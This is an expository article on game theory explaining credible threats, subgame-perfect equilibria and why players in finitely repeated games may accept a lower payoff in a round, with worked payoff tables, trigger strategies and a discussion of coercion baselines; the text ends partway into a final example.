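# Credible threats in finitely repeated games, and why a player may accept a lower payoff in a round

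## What are a repeated game, a subgame-perfect equilibrium and a credible threat?

A repeated game is a model in game theory in which the same players face the same situation several times, and each sees what the others did before choosing again. When everyone knows in advance how many times they will play, the game is finitely repeated. A rough example is two contractors who will bid against each other in six annual auctions and then never again.

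A player's choice in one round can change how the others behave in the next. The player may therefore pass up the action with the highest immediate payoff because taking it would reduce later payoffs by more than it gains. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, warns at the outset that such a choice may look irrational to anyone who considers that round alone. If the others would not actually carry out the response the player fears, the sacrifice is pointless. Game theorists have a precise test for whether they would, which requires some definitions.

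### A single round

The game that the players repeat is the stage game, written G. It consists of a list of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, work with a very small one. With friendlier names for the actions, it looks like this:

| | Left | Right |
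|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

One player picks a row and, at the same time, the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's. If they choose Down and Left, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1.

A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. The row player's best response to Left is Up, which earns 3 instead of 2. The best response to Right is Down, which earns 1 instead of 0. The column player gets 1 in every cell, so any action by that player is always a best response.

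In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A stage equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The table has two stage equilibria in pure strategies, where each player picks one action with certainty. These are (Up, Left) and (Down, Right). (Down, Left) is not a stage equilibrium because the row player could get 3 instead of 2 by switching to Up.

A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over actions, and players who use one compare average payoffs. Suppose the column player tosses a fair coin between Left and Right. The row player expects 1.5 from Up (half of 3) and 1.5 from Down (half of 2 plus half of 1). Both players are then indifferent between their two actions, so this is also a stage equilibrium. Yang and Rinard write V1 for the set of payoffs that player 1 can receive in stage equilibria, and V2 for player 2's. With pure strategies only,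 V1 in this game is {1, 3} and V2 is {1}. With mixed strategies, V1 contains every number from 1 to 3, and V2 is still {1}.

### Many rounds

In the finitely repeated game G(T), the players play G exactly T times. T is common knowledge, and everyone observes each round's actions before the next round begins. A history is a list of every player's actions in all rounds so far. Before round 1, the only history is the empty one. If G is the game above, there are four possible histories before round 2, one for each cell, and sixteen before round 3.

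A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs over the rounds. If players care less about later rounds, payoffs are weighted by 1 in round 1, δ in round 2, δ² in round 3 and so on, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 now. Yang and Rinard add the payoffs without discounting. Others, such as Modica (2025) in *Notes for Repeated Games*, divide the sum by the number of rounds, T, to get an average per round, which doesn't change how any player ranks the outcomes.

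A strategy in G(T) specifies what a player will do after every possible history. In a two-by-two game played twice, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, a strategy specifies five actions, one for round 1 and one for each of the four histories that may precede round 2. With three rounds, it specifies 21 actions, so each player has over two million pure strategies.

Some of those entries concern histories that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, concedes that "strategy" is a poor word for a plan that includes such entries, and suggests reading them as what the player would do after a mistake. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, instead suggest reading them as the other players' beliefs about what would happen after those histories, which the other players need in order to make their own decisions.

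Because the plan covers every history, it already contains any threats. Suppose the column player's strategy in G(2) includes playing Left in round 2 if the row player chose Down in round 1, and Right if she chose Up. This is a threat even if nobody states it, because the row player earns more against Left than against Right whatever she does. Yang and Rinard describe threats of this kind as implicit in the strategies. Slantchev (2004) notes in *Game Theory* that when players randomise, a strategy can depend on the opponent's past actions but not on the probabilities behind them, so a player can punish only the actions.

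The path of play is the sequence of actions that results if everyone follows their strategies (or one of several possible sequences, if they mix). Histories that it never passes through are off the path. In a two-round version of the game above, with pure strategies, the players reach one of the four second-round histories, and the threats are in their plans for the other three.

### A threat nobody would carry out

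A Nash equilibrium of a whole repeated game is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by switching alone, just as in a single round. For games that unfold over time this requirement turns out to be too weak. The standard illustration has only two moves. In Osborne's version, a challenger decides whether to enter a market (In) or stay away (Out). If it enters, the incumbent decides whether to acquiesce or fight. The challenger's payoff comes first:

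| | Acquiesce | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| In | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Out | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

(In, Acquiesce) and (Out, Fight) are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the challenger stays out because it gets 1 by doing so and would get 0 if it entered and the incumbent fought. Planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, because the challenger stays out and the incumbent never has to act on the plan.

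But suppose the challenger enters anyway. The incumbent now gets 1 for acquiescing and 0 for fighting, so it will acquiesce. Osborne argues that an earlier announcement that it would fight would not be credible, because after entry its only incentive is to acquiesce. A challenger who anticipates this will enter. The Nash requirement doesn't rule out the threat because it applies to whole plans judged from the start of the game, and a bad plan for a situation that never arises doesn't lower a player's payoff.

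If the incumbent could commit in advance to fighting, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would be better off. Osborne and Rubinstein accept the table as a reasonable model of that case. In G(T), no player can make such a commitment, and every player chooses afresh in each round.

### Subgame perfection

A subgame is the part of a game that remains after a given history. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed this concept in 1965, in a German-language paper on oligopoly. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994), he called it the simplest refinement of Nash's concept.

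In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten explained that his original definition of a perfect equilibrium was meant to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in unreached subgames. The definition had not removed every difficulty with unreached parts of a game, so he gave the word "perfect" to a stricter concept and renamed the old one "subgame perfect". Yang and Rinard use the older concept for finitely repeated games.

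In the entry game, the subgame after In consists of one decision by the incumbent. Fight is not optimal there, so (Out, Fight) is not subgame-perfect, and (In, Acquiesce) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In a repeated game G(T), every history of fewer than T rounds begins a subgame. After k rounds, the remaining game is G(T − k). Payoffs already earned make no difference, because they add the same constant to a player's total whatever happens next. So strategies are subgame perfect in G(T) if, after every history of length k, for each k from 0 to T − 1, they prescribe a Nash equilibrium of G(T − k). A credible threat is a punishment that is itself equilibrium play in the subgame where it would be carried out.

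A threat is credible if the punisher cannot do better by backing down, even if backing down would be just as good. In Osborne's variant of the entry game, the incumbent gets 1 from either fighting or giving in, so (Out, Fight) is subgame perfect. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, one player proposes a split of two indivisible units of a good, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. Every split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, even the one that leaves the proposer with nothing. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, either the proposer keeps both units or each player gets one. The even split survives because the responder loses nothing by refusing an offer of zero. Readers may fairly find threats that rest on indifference unconvincing, and the same objection applies to the column player in the first table, who is indifferent about everything.

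Empty threats can also hide inside a repeated game. Modica gives an example that starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D), defecting always pays more, and yet both do better if both cooperate. Modica adds a purely punitive action, P:

| | Cooperate (C) | Defect (D) | Punish (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −1, 0 |
| Defect (D) | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
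| Punish (P) | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The players play this game twice. Each plans to choose C in round 1, then in round 2 to choose D if the other player chose C and P otherwise. A player who follows the plan earns 3 + 1 = 4. A player who defects in round 1 earns 4 in that round, but the other player then chooses P, which leaves the defector with at most −1 in round 2 and at most 3 in total. So the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

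These strategies are not subgame perfect. If one player defects, the other is supposed to respond with P. The defector, having seen the other player choose C, will play D, and against D the punisher earns 0 from P and 1 from D. P earns less than D against every action in the table, so the threat works only if neither player tests it by defecting.

### Checking a plan

With three rounds, each player already has two million strategies, so comparing each one with every alternative is impractical. The one-deviation test makes this unnecessary. In a finite game, strategies are subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by changing only the action at that history and then returning to the original strategy.

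The argument for it works backwards. Suppose that no single departure raises a player's payoff anywhere, but some longer series of departures does. The series has a last departure because the game has a fixed length. From that point on the player departs only once, and single departures do not raise her payoff, so she can undo it and lose nothing. The shorter series that remains gives her at least as high a payoff. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single departure that still raises her payoff, which contradicts the assumption.

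At each history, then, the test compares a gain now with a loss later. The deviation gain is the most a player can add to the current round's payoff by departing from the prescribed action. The punishment loss is what the player gives up in later rounds because of how the others respond. Compliance is optimal if

deviation gain ≤ punishment loss,

with the right-hand side multiplied by δ if players discount and measure the loss from the next round on. (If the others punish different departures differently, each departure needs its own comparison.) In Modica's example the first round passes: the gain is 4 − 3 = 1 and the loss is 1 − (−1) = 2. The second round after a defection fails, because the punisher gains 1 by switching from P to D and there is no later round in which to lose anything.

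In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players must play a stage equilibrium in the last round, T, after *every* history, because no later loss can offset a gain from deviating. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires this only on the equilibrium path, which is why P is a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

Repeating a stage equilibrium in every round, regardless of what has happened, is also always subgame perfect. Modica's proof is that if the others' future play does not depend on what a player does today, she should give her best response in the stage game, which the stage equilibrium already prescribes. The same reasoning covers a timetable of stage equilibria that nobody's behaviour can alter, such as (Up, Left) in odd rounds and (Down, Right) in even ones. The remaining question is when a game has other subgame-perfect equilibria.

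Any other subgame-perfect equilibrium needs credible threats. In the last round, players can reward or punish earlier play only by choosing among stage equilibria, so at least one player must prefer one stage equilibrium to another. In the first table, the row player prefers (Up, Left), which gives her 3, to (Down, Right), which gives her 1. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one stage equilibrium, so players cannot make a credible threat in the last round or, by backward induction, in any earlier round.

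### Two meanings of "off-equilibrium"

Game theorists use "off-equilibrium" in two senses, and arguments on this subject often involve both. It can describe a history that play never reaches if everyone follows the strategies, such as entry when the strategies are (Out, Fight). It can also describe actions within a round that are not a stage equilibrium, such as (Down, Left). Yang and Rinard call the second off-Nash play, or local suboptimality, because some player could earn more in that round by acting differently.

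In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a last-round punishment is off the path but is still an ordinary stage equilibrium. Players may, however, choose locally suboptimal actions on the path in any round but the last. Yang and Rinard's definition covers off-Nash play wherever the strategies prescribe it, on the path or off. A locally suboptimal action can still be optimal in the game as a whole. For example, a row player who accepts 2 when she could get 3 by playing Up may be maximising her total payoff, if the others would respond to Up with a stage equilibrium she likes less. They would have no reason to deviate from that equilibrium, so she has reason to believe they would play it.

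## Why would a player accept less in one round?

In Yang and Rinard's table, the row player earns 2 if she plays Down against Left and 3 if she plays Up. Yang and Rinard give a plan for two rounds under which she plays Down anyway:

- In round 1, play (Down, Left).
- In round 2, play (Up, Left) if the row player chose Down in round 1, and (Down, Right) if she chose Up.

If she follows the plan, she gets 2 and then 3, for a total of 5. If she plays Up in round 1, she gets 3 and then 1, for a total of 4. She accepts 1 less in the first round because playing Up would lower her payoff in the second by 2.

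### Checking every history

The plan is subgame perfect only if it survives a check at all five histories.

| Round 1 actions | Plan for round 2 | Row's total | Column's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, Left | Down, Right | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Up, Right | Down, Right | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Down, Left | Up, Left | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Down, Right | Up, Left | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

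In round 2, the plan calls for a stage equilibrium after each of the four histories, so neither player can gain by doing something else. If the row player took the 3 in round 1, the column player punishes her by playing Right. She can't escape the punishment, because Up then earns her 0 and Down earns her 1.

For round 1, MIT OpenCourseWare recommends adding the payoffs that will follow to each cell of the stage game, then looking for a Nash equilibrium. The totals above are that enlarged game. Down is now better for the row player whatever the column player does, because it earns 5 instead of 4 against Left and 4 instead of 1 against Right. If the row player plays Down, the column player gets 2 either way. So (Down, Left) is an equilibrium of the enlarged game, although it isn't one of the stage game.

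The plan ignores the column player's own behaviour in round 1, because he is indifferent between his actions and needs no threat.

Play in round 2 has to depend on what the row player did in round 1. If the players were going to choose (Down, Right) in round 2 regardless, she would compare 2 + 1 = 3 with 3 + 1 = 4 and play Up in round 1. If they were going to choose (Up, Left) regardless, she would compare 5 with 6 and also play Up. A punishment or reward gives her no reason to comply if she receives it whatever she does.

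### How large must the punishment be?

A player who deviates gains 3 − 2 = 1 but then loses 3 − 1 = 2 from the punishment, so the threatened loss is twice as large as it needs to be to deter deviation.

When one round of punishment is too small, the players can use several. Suppose that k rounds remain after the sacrifice. In each of them the players choose a stage equilibrium worth H to the row player if she complied, and one worth L if she did not. If g is her deviation gain, she complies when

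g ≤ k(H − L).

Yang and Rinard use this inequality to prove part of their general theorem, by making the game long enough that the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. In an example with only pure strategies, the row player's payoff at (Down, Left) changes from 2 to −2. The two stage equilibria remain, but her gain from deviating rises to 5. Two rounds of punishment reduce her payoff by only 4, while three reduce it by 6, so she can be made to accept −2 in the first round of a four-round game. Her total is then −2 + 9 = 7, compared with 3 + 3 = 6 if she deviates.

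This calculation gives payoffs in rounds 1 and 4 equal weight. With a discount factor δ, the row player in the original example gets 2 + 3δ from complying and 3 + δ from deviating, so she complies only if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.4, complying is worth 3.2 and deviating is worth 3.4.

Over several rounds the condition becomes

g ≤ (H − L)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

Discounting does more than lengthen the punishment that the players need. In the version with −2, the sum in the second bracket must reach 2.5. At δ = 0.9, three rounds give about 2.44, which just misses, and four are enough. At δ = 0.7 the sum never exceeds 2.34 however many rounds follow. With pure strategies she can always get at least 1 in a round and never more than 3, so no pure-strategy threat of any length will make her accept −2. (If the players can mix, a harsher stage equilibrium becomes available, worth only 0.5 to her, and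 six rounds of it are enough.)

### Is this delayed gratification?

Yang and Rinard write that locally suboptimal behaviour reflects phenomena such as delayed gratification, threats and enforced cooperation. The term "delayed gratification" fits the order of the payoffs here, since the row player takes 2 and then 3 when she could have had 3 and then 1. In everyday use it also suggests resisting temptation, which the example doesn't require. She compares the totals, 5 and 4, and picks the larger. Even with ordinary discounting, she ranks the two streams the same way a week before the game as she does when she chooses.

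Self-control matters if the row player is present-biased, meaning that she gives the current round extra weight whenever it arrives. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, use a standard model in which a player weights the current payoff by 1, the next by βδ, the one after by βδ² and so on. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, measures the bias, and β = 1 means there is none. The row player now complies only if βδ is at least 1/2.

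Suppose δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. In round 1, she values compliance at 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 3.35 and deviation at 3 + 0.45 = 3.45, so she plays Up. One period earlier, both rounds would have been in the future, and β would have reduced them equally. She would have compared 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 with 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 and planned to play Down. This player does have a self-control problem. She abandons her plan to wait for the 3, so the threat doesn't deter her from deviating.

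In this game, a player who is willing to comply when the round arrives (βδ ≥ 1/2) must also have been willing in advance (δ ≥ 1/2). Chade and colleagues prove more generally that, in infinitely repeated games, players' present and future preferences don't conflict over an equilibrium in which deviating always lowers a player's later payoffs.

They also give an example of what can go wrong when an equilibrium lacks that property. Two players with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7 repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. Under the plan, player 2 defects in one round, although cooperating would lead to better play afterwards. When that round arrives, she prefers to defect, which she values at an average of 8/7 per round, against 1 for cooperating. A round earlier, she would have preferred to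 plan on cooperating. No single change of action helps her at the moment she makes it, so the one-deviation test described in the last section does not detect the conflict. Chade and colleagues find that players can always produce the same path without such a conflict by responding to any deviation with the deviator's worst equilibrium.

### Who wants this equilibrium?

The row player gets 5, which is more than the 4 she would get by deviating. But she would get 6 if the players chose (Up, Left) twice, which is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The column player gets 2 in both equilibria, so the threat lowers the row player's payoff by 1 and benefits nobody.

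An equilibrium can include a lower payoff in one round even if it would be strange for rational players to choose that outcome together. The row player would prefer (Up, Left) in both rounds, but she can't get there alone because the column player will answer Up with Right. He has no incentive to keep or change this response.

A small change to his payoffs gives him a motive. Let him receive 1 whenever the row player chooses Up and 4 whenever she chooses Down:

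| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |

His own action still makes no difference to his payoff, so every best response is the same as before. (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) remain stage equilibria, and the two-round plan remains subgame perfect. The totals, however, look quite different:

| Actions in rounds 1 and 2 | Row's total | Column's total, original game | Column's total, changed game |
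|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) twice | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| (Down, Left), then (Up, Left), under the threat | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| (Up, Left), then (Down, Right), on a fixed timetable | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| (Down, Right) twice | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Compared with (Up, Left) twice, the threat now extracts a concession. The row player gives up 1 and the column player gains 3.

Threats can be much more lopsided than this. MIT OpenCourseWare works through a three-action game with one stage equilibrium worth 3 to each player and another worth 1 to each. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two-round version, the row player accepts 0 in round 1 while the column player collects 5. They then play the better stage equilibrium, and would have played the worse one if she had refused. Refusing would gain her 1 immediately and cost her 2 later, so she accepts. She ends up with 3 and the column player with 8, when playing the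 better equilibrium twice would have given them 6 each. (In other games a threat can raise everyone's total.)

### Reward or coercion?

The row player in the changed game naturally seems to yield to a threat, but the column player could more kindly describe his plan as a promise to play the equilibrium she likes in round 2 if she helps him in round 1. Either way, her incentive is the difference between 3 and 1 in round 2. Calling the 3 a reward assumes she would otherwise have received 1, while calling the 1 a punishment assumes she would otherwise have received 3.

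Philosophers have faced the same problem when defining coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* points out that a conditional threat and an ordinary offer have the same logical structure. The difference between them depends on a baseline, the situation the recipient would have been in without the proposal.

In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens (1988) gives a test that applies easily to the game: compare the value of each option under a proposal with its value if nobody had made the proposal. The proposal is an offer if it only raises the value of complying, a threat if it only lowers the value of refusing, and a "throffer" if it does both. Stevens takes the last term from the philosopher Hillel Steiner.

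Under the two-round plan, Down gives the row player a total of 5 and Up gives her 4. To apply the test, suppose that the column player would play Left in round 1 anyway, and ask which equilibrium the players would have chosen in round 2 if it hadn't depended on her:

| Round 2 without the plan | Total from Down | Total from Up | What the plan changes | Stevens's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left), worth 3 | 5 | 6 | Lowers Up to 4 | Threat |
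| (Down, Right), worth 1 | 3 | 4 | Raises Down to 5 | Offer |
| The coin-toss equilibrium, worth 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Raises Down to 5 and lowers Up to 4 | Throffer |

The strategies are identical in all three lines. We can't determine which line applies from the payoff table and the definition of equilibrium, because a repeated game has no default.

Outside the game, people could base the baseline on history or morality. Kiener's *Coercion* describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between a statistical baseline, what normally happens, and a moral one, what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline but a threat by the moral one. When the baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which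 makes this proposal a threat. Stevens instead classifies it as a coercive offer, so on his view, showing that a proposal is an offer does not show that the recipient was free of coercion.

A row player who has only ever known (Down, Right) is in a similar position, though nobody is beating her. The plan improves on what she is used to, but she may still think she was entitled to (Up, Left) all along. Her preferences alone can't settle which baseline to use, since she would always choose the one worth 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if preferences decided every case, an employer who threatened to fire workers for shirking would be coercing them, since they would like to be paid for nothing.

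In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) focuses instead on the player making the proposal. He observes that a promise requires a sacrifice from its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat requires one when it fails. In the original game, the column player sacrifices nothing in either case. In the changed game, he gets 1 in round 2 if the row player complied and 4 if she did not. By this measure he has made a promise, because her compliance obliges him to give up the 4. His total is 5 whether she complies (4 + 1) or refuses (1 + 4), so he seems to have no reason to hope that she complies.

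The payoffs alone therefore don't establish coercion. Nozick's conditions for coercion, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include that the coercer aims to stop the other person from doing something and communicates a claim about the consequences. In the original game, the column player has nothing to gain from such an aim, and nobody communicates in either game. The word "coercion" fits best if the players would otherwise have chosen (Up, Left) twice and the column player deliberately set out to change that. Game theorists who call the plan a threat mean only that later play depends on earlier play in a way that makes deviation unprofitable.

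### What counts as locally suboptimal play

Yang and Rinard formally define locally suboptimal play without reference to motives or baselines. It occurs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of G(T) if, for some k from 0 to T − 1, the strategies prescribe something other than a stage equilibrium after some history of k rounds. In the two-round example, k = 0 and the history is empty.

Whether a player's action is locally optimal depends on what her other actions would have earned against the same opposing action, not on how low her payoff is. At (Down, Right), the row player gets only 1, but her play is locally optimal because Down is her best response to Right. At (Down, Left), she gets 2, but her play is locally suboptimal because Up would have earned her 3 against Left.

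The definition also applies to the strategies players follow rather than the actions they happen to take. If both players toss coins in the mixed stage equilibrium, they will sometimes play (Down, Left) by chance. This is not locally suboptimal play, because each player's coin toss is a best response to the other's.

The history also does not have to be one that the players reach. Suppose they play the original game three times and plan to choose (Up, Left) in every round, but will use the two-round plan for the rest of the game if the row player chooses Down in round 1. She gets 9 by following these strategies and 2 + 5 = 7 by starting with Down, so she starts with Up. Every round on the path is a stage equilibrium. Locally suboptimal play still occurs under the definition, because the strategies prescribe (Down, Left) in round 2 if she starts with Down.

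Counting locally suboptimal play that occurs only after unreached histories doesn't change which stage games allow such play for some number of rounds. If it occurs after an unreached history of k rounds, the strategies from that point on form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the shorter game G(T − k). In that game, the suboptimal play occurs in the first round, which the players always reach.

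## How do threats enforce cooperation that benefits everyone?

In the last section's original game, the threat cost the row player 1 and helped nobody. In the changed version, it moved payoff from her to the column player. A threat can also leave both players better off, and the prisoner's dilemma is a natural place to look for one, since both players would gain if each could count on the other to cooperate. The ordinary version has a single stage equilibrium, which leaves the players nothing to threaten each other with in the last round. A third action, P, gives them something:

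| | Cooperate (C) | Defect (D) | Punish (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Defect (D) | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Punish (P) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without P, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A player gets 1 more from D than from C if the other player cooperates, and 3 more if the other player defects. Each player gets 1 if both choose P, and nothing if only one does.

The game has two pure stage equilibria, (D, D) and (P, P). The best reply to D is D, which gives a player 3, and the best reply to P is P, which gives 1. Any other reply to either action gives 0. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses D with probability 1/4 and P with probability 3/4. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 0.75 (1/4 × 3 for D and 3/4 × 1 for P), which is less than the 1 each player gets from (P, P). The plans below don't need this mixed equilibrium.

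In Modica's game in the first section, P earned less than D against every action, so no player would have carried out the punishment. Here P is the best response to P, so a player who expects the other to punish does best by punishing too.

### The plan

Suppose the players repeat this game T times and follow these strategies:

- In rounds 1 to T − 1, play C if both players have always played C.
- In round T, play D if both players have always played C.
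- After any other history, play P in every remaining round.

Game theorists call a plan like this a trigger strategy, because one deviation sets off the punishment. *Cooperative equilibria in finite horizon noncooperative supergames* (1985) gave conditions on a game's stage equilibria under which trigger strategies form an equilibrium.

After any deviation, the players choose (P, P) in every remaining round, whatever else happens. This is subgame perfect because repeating a stage equilibrium always is. In round T, they choose either (D, D) or (P, P), both of which are stage equilibria, so neither player can gain by deviating. Only the cooperative rounds remain to be checked.

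Cooperation is hardest to sustain in the next-to-last round. A player who defects then gets 5 instead of 4, but gets 1 instead of 3 in the last round. Defecting gains 1 and loses 2, so the player cooperates. One round earlier, the gain is still 1, but the player loses 3 in the next-to-last round as well as 2 in the last. In general, with n rounds still to come, a player who follows the plan gets a total of 4n + 3 from the current round on, and one who defects gets 5 + n. The difference, 3n − 2, is positive for every n ≥ 1 and grows with n.

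Each player's total is 4(T − 1) + 3 = 4T − 1. If the players chose a stage equilibrium in every round, neither could get more than 3T. The threat raises each player's total by 1 in a two-round game (7 instead of 6) and by 9 in a ten-round game (39 instead of 30).

### One round of punishment can protect a long game

Playing (P, P) for the rest of the game is a more severe response to an early defection than necessary. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) treats a repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an "end-game", and the key factor is how large a punishment the players can threaten in the end-game. One of its results applies here. If some outcome is better for everyone than a stage equilibrium, and the threat in the end-game exceeds the gain from deviating, then sufficiently patient players can sustain that outcome for any number of rounds before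 the end-game.

Here the last round can serve as the end-game. After a defection, the players go back to (D, D) and choose (P, P) only in round T. The table gives a player's payoff in a ten-round game, counted from the round in which the player considers defecting:

| Round | Follow the plan | Defect, then (P, P) to the end | Defect, then (D, D) until a final (P, P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 14 | 30 |
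| 5 | 23 | 10 | 18 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The milder plan still deters defection in every round. In round 9, the only deterrent is the threat of (P, P) in round 10. A player who defects in round 8 gains 1, then loses 1 in round 9 because cooperation has ended and 2 in round 10 because of the punishment. The earlier a player defects, the larger the share of the loss that comes from missed cooperation.

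The players can't drop the final (P, P) altogether. If (D, D) followed a defection right to the end, a defector in round 9 would get 5 + 3 = 8 instead of 7. Cooperation would fail in round 9, then in round 8 for the same reason, and so on back to the start. Benoît and Krishna describe the end-game as preventing this unravelling, even though its payoffs are small compared with those of a long game.

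### How long must the closing phase be?

One closing round of (D, D) is enough to deter defection because defecting gains a player only 1, while the punishment takes away 2. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the stage equilibria would stay the same, but the gain would rise to 3. A player would then defect in the next-to-last round, getting 7 + 1 = 8 over the last two rounds instead of 4 + 3 = 7.

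The players can solve this by ending cooperation one round sooner and choosing (D, D) in the last two rounds. In the last cooperative round, following the plan then yields a total of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, while defecting yields 7 + 1 + 1 = 9.

The last section's condition for a single sacrifice, g ≤ k(H − L), also applies to the last cooperative round. Here g is the gain from defecting, k is the number of closing rounds, and H and L are the payoffs in the good and bad stage equilibria. The closing phase therefore needs

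k = g / (H − L), rounded up.

Cooperating for many rounds takes many sacrifices, and the threat has to cover each of them. But it never has to cover more than one at a time, since the first defection ends cooperation for good. Let c be the payoff from mutual cooperation. If m more cooperative rounds lie ahead, a defector loses

m(c − L) + k(H − L),

which is at least as much as in the last cooperative round. A closing phase that is long enough for that round is long enough for all the earlier ones.

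T doesn't appear in the formula for k. The players need the same closing phase in a game of a thousand rounds as in one of ten, and the average payoff per round is

c − k(c − H) / T,

which approaches c as T grows. The next table varies two of the payoffs in the three-action game:

| Lone defector gets | (P, P) pays | Gain, g | H − L | Closing rounds, k | Average over 10 rounds | Average over 100 rounds |
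|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.99 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.98 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.4 | 3.94 |

In the bottom row, (P, P) is almost as good as (D, D), so the players need six rounds to make the threat large enough. With (P, P) as the punishment, they can't cooperate at all unless the game lasts at least seven rounds. (The mixed equilibrium, worth about 1.36 to each player here, is a harsher punishment, and with it two closing rounds are enough.)

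If the players have different gains or equilibrium payoffs, the closing phase has to be long enough for whoever needs more rounds. It may have to be even longer if they prefer different stage equilibria. In their general proof, Yang and Rinard set aside 2k rounds instead of k.

Less patient players also need a longer closing phase. In the original three-action game, one closing round is enough if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, since the player compares a gain of 1 now with a loss of 2δ. At δ = 0.4, the players need two closing rounds, which make the loss 2 × (0.4 + 0.16) = 1.12, more than the gain of 1. At δ = 1/3 or below, no number of closing rounds makes the threat of (P, P) large enough to deter a deviation.

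### An example with a round to spare

Rounding up can leave a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Modica borrows a game from a textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, a lone defector gets 4, and the two stage equilibria give 1 and 1/2. The gain from defecting is 1 and the gap between the equilibria is 1/2, so the formula gives two closing rounds. In the last cooperative round, a player then gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 by cooperating and 4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 5 by defecting. The strategies are still subgame perfect, but a third closing round would break the tie in favor of cooperating.

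Yang and Rinard use an extra round of this kind in their own example. With their actions renamed to match the ones above, the stage game is:

| | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| D | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| P | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stage game has three equilibria. (D, D) pays each player 2, and (P, P) pays each player 1. In the third, each player tosses a coin to choose between D and P, and the expected payoff is also 1 each. If the players choose a stage equilibrium in every round, each can therefore earn at most 2T over T rounds.

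In Yang and Rinard's plan, the players choose (C, C) for T − 2 rounds and then (D, D) twice. If either player deviates, both play P for the rest of the game. Deviating from (C, C) gains a player 1, but the player then loses 1 in each closing round because (P, P) replaces (D, D). A player who deviates in the last cooperative round therefore gains 1 and loses 2. With only one closing round, the gain and loss would be equal.

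Each player gets 3(T − 2) + 4 = 3T − 2, which is more than 2T whenever T is greater than 2. In a three-round game, that means 7 instead of 6, and in a hundred-round game, 298 instead of 200. Yang and Rinard conclude that this equilibrium strictly dominates every subgame-perfect equilibrium without locally suboptimal play, meaning that both players get more. (With a single closing round, they would get one more each, 3T − 1.)

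Punishing is also less risky here than in the first table. A player who switches to P earns 1 whether the other player also chooses P or continues with D. In the first table, playing P against D earns 0.

### The third action can be a reward

In the games so far, mutual defection is the good equilibrium and the third action provides the bad one. An exercise in Ali's *Notes for Economics 200c* (2011) reverses these roles. Each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4. If both players choose the third action, each gets x. For any positive x, this is a stage equilibrium that both prefer to mutual defection.

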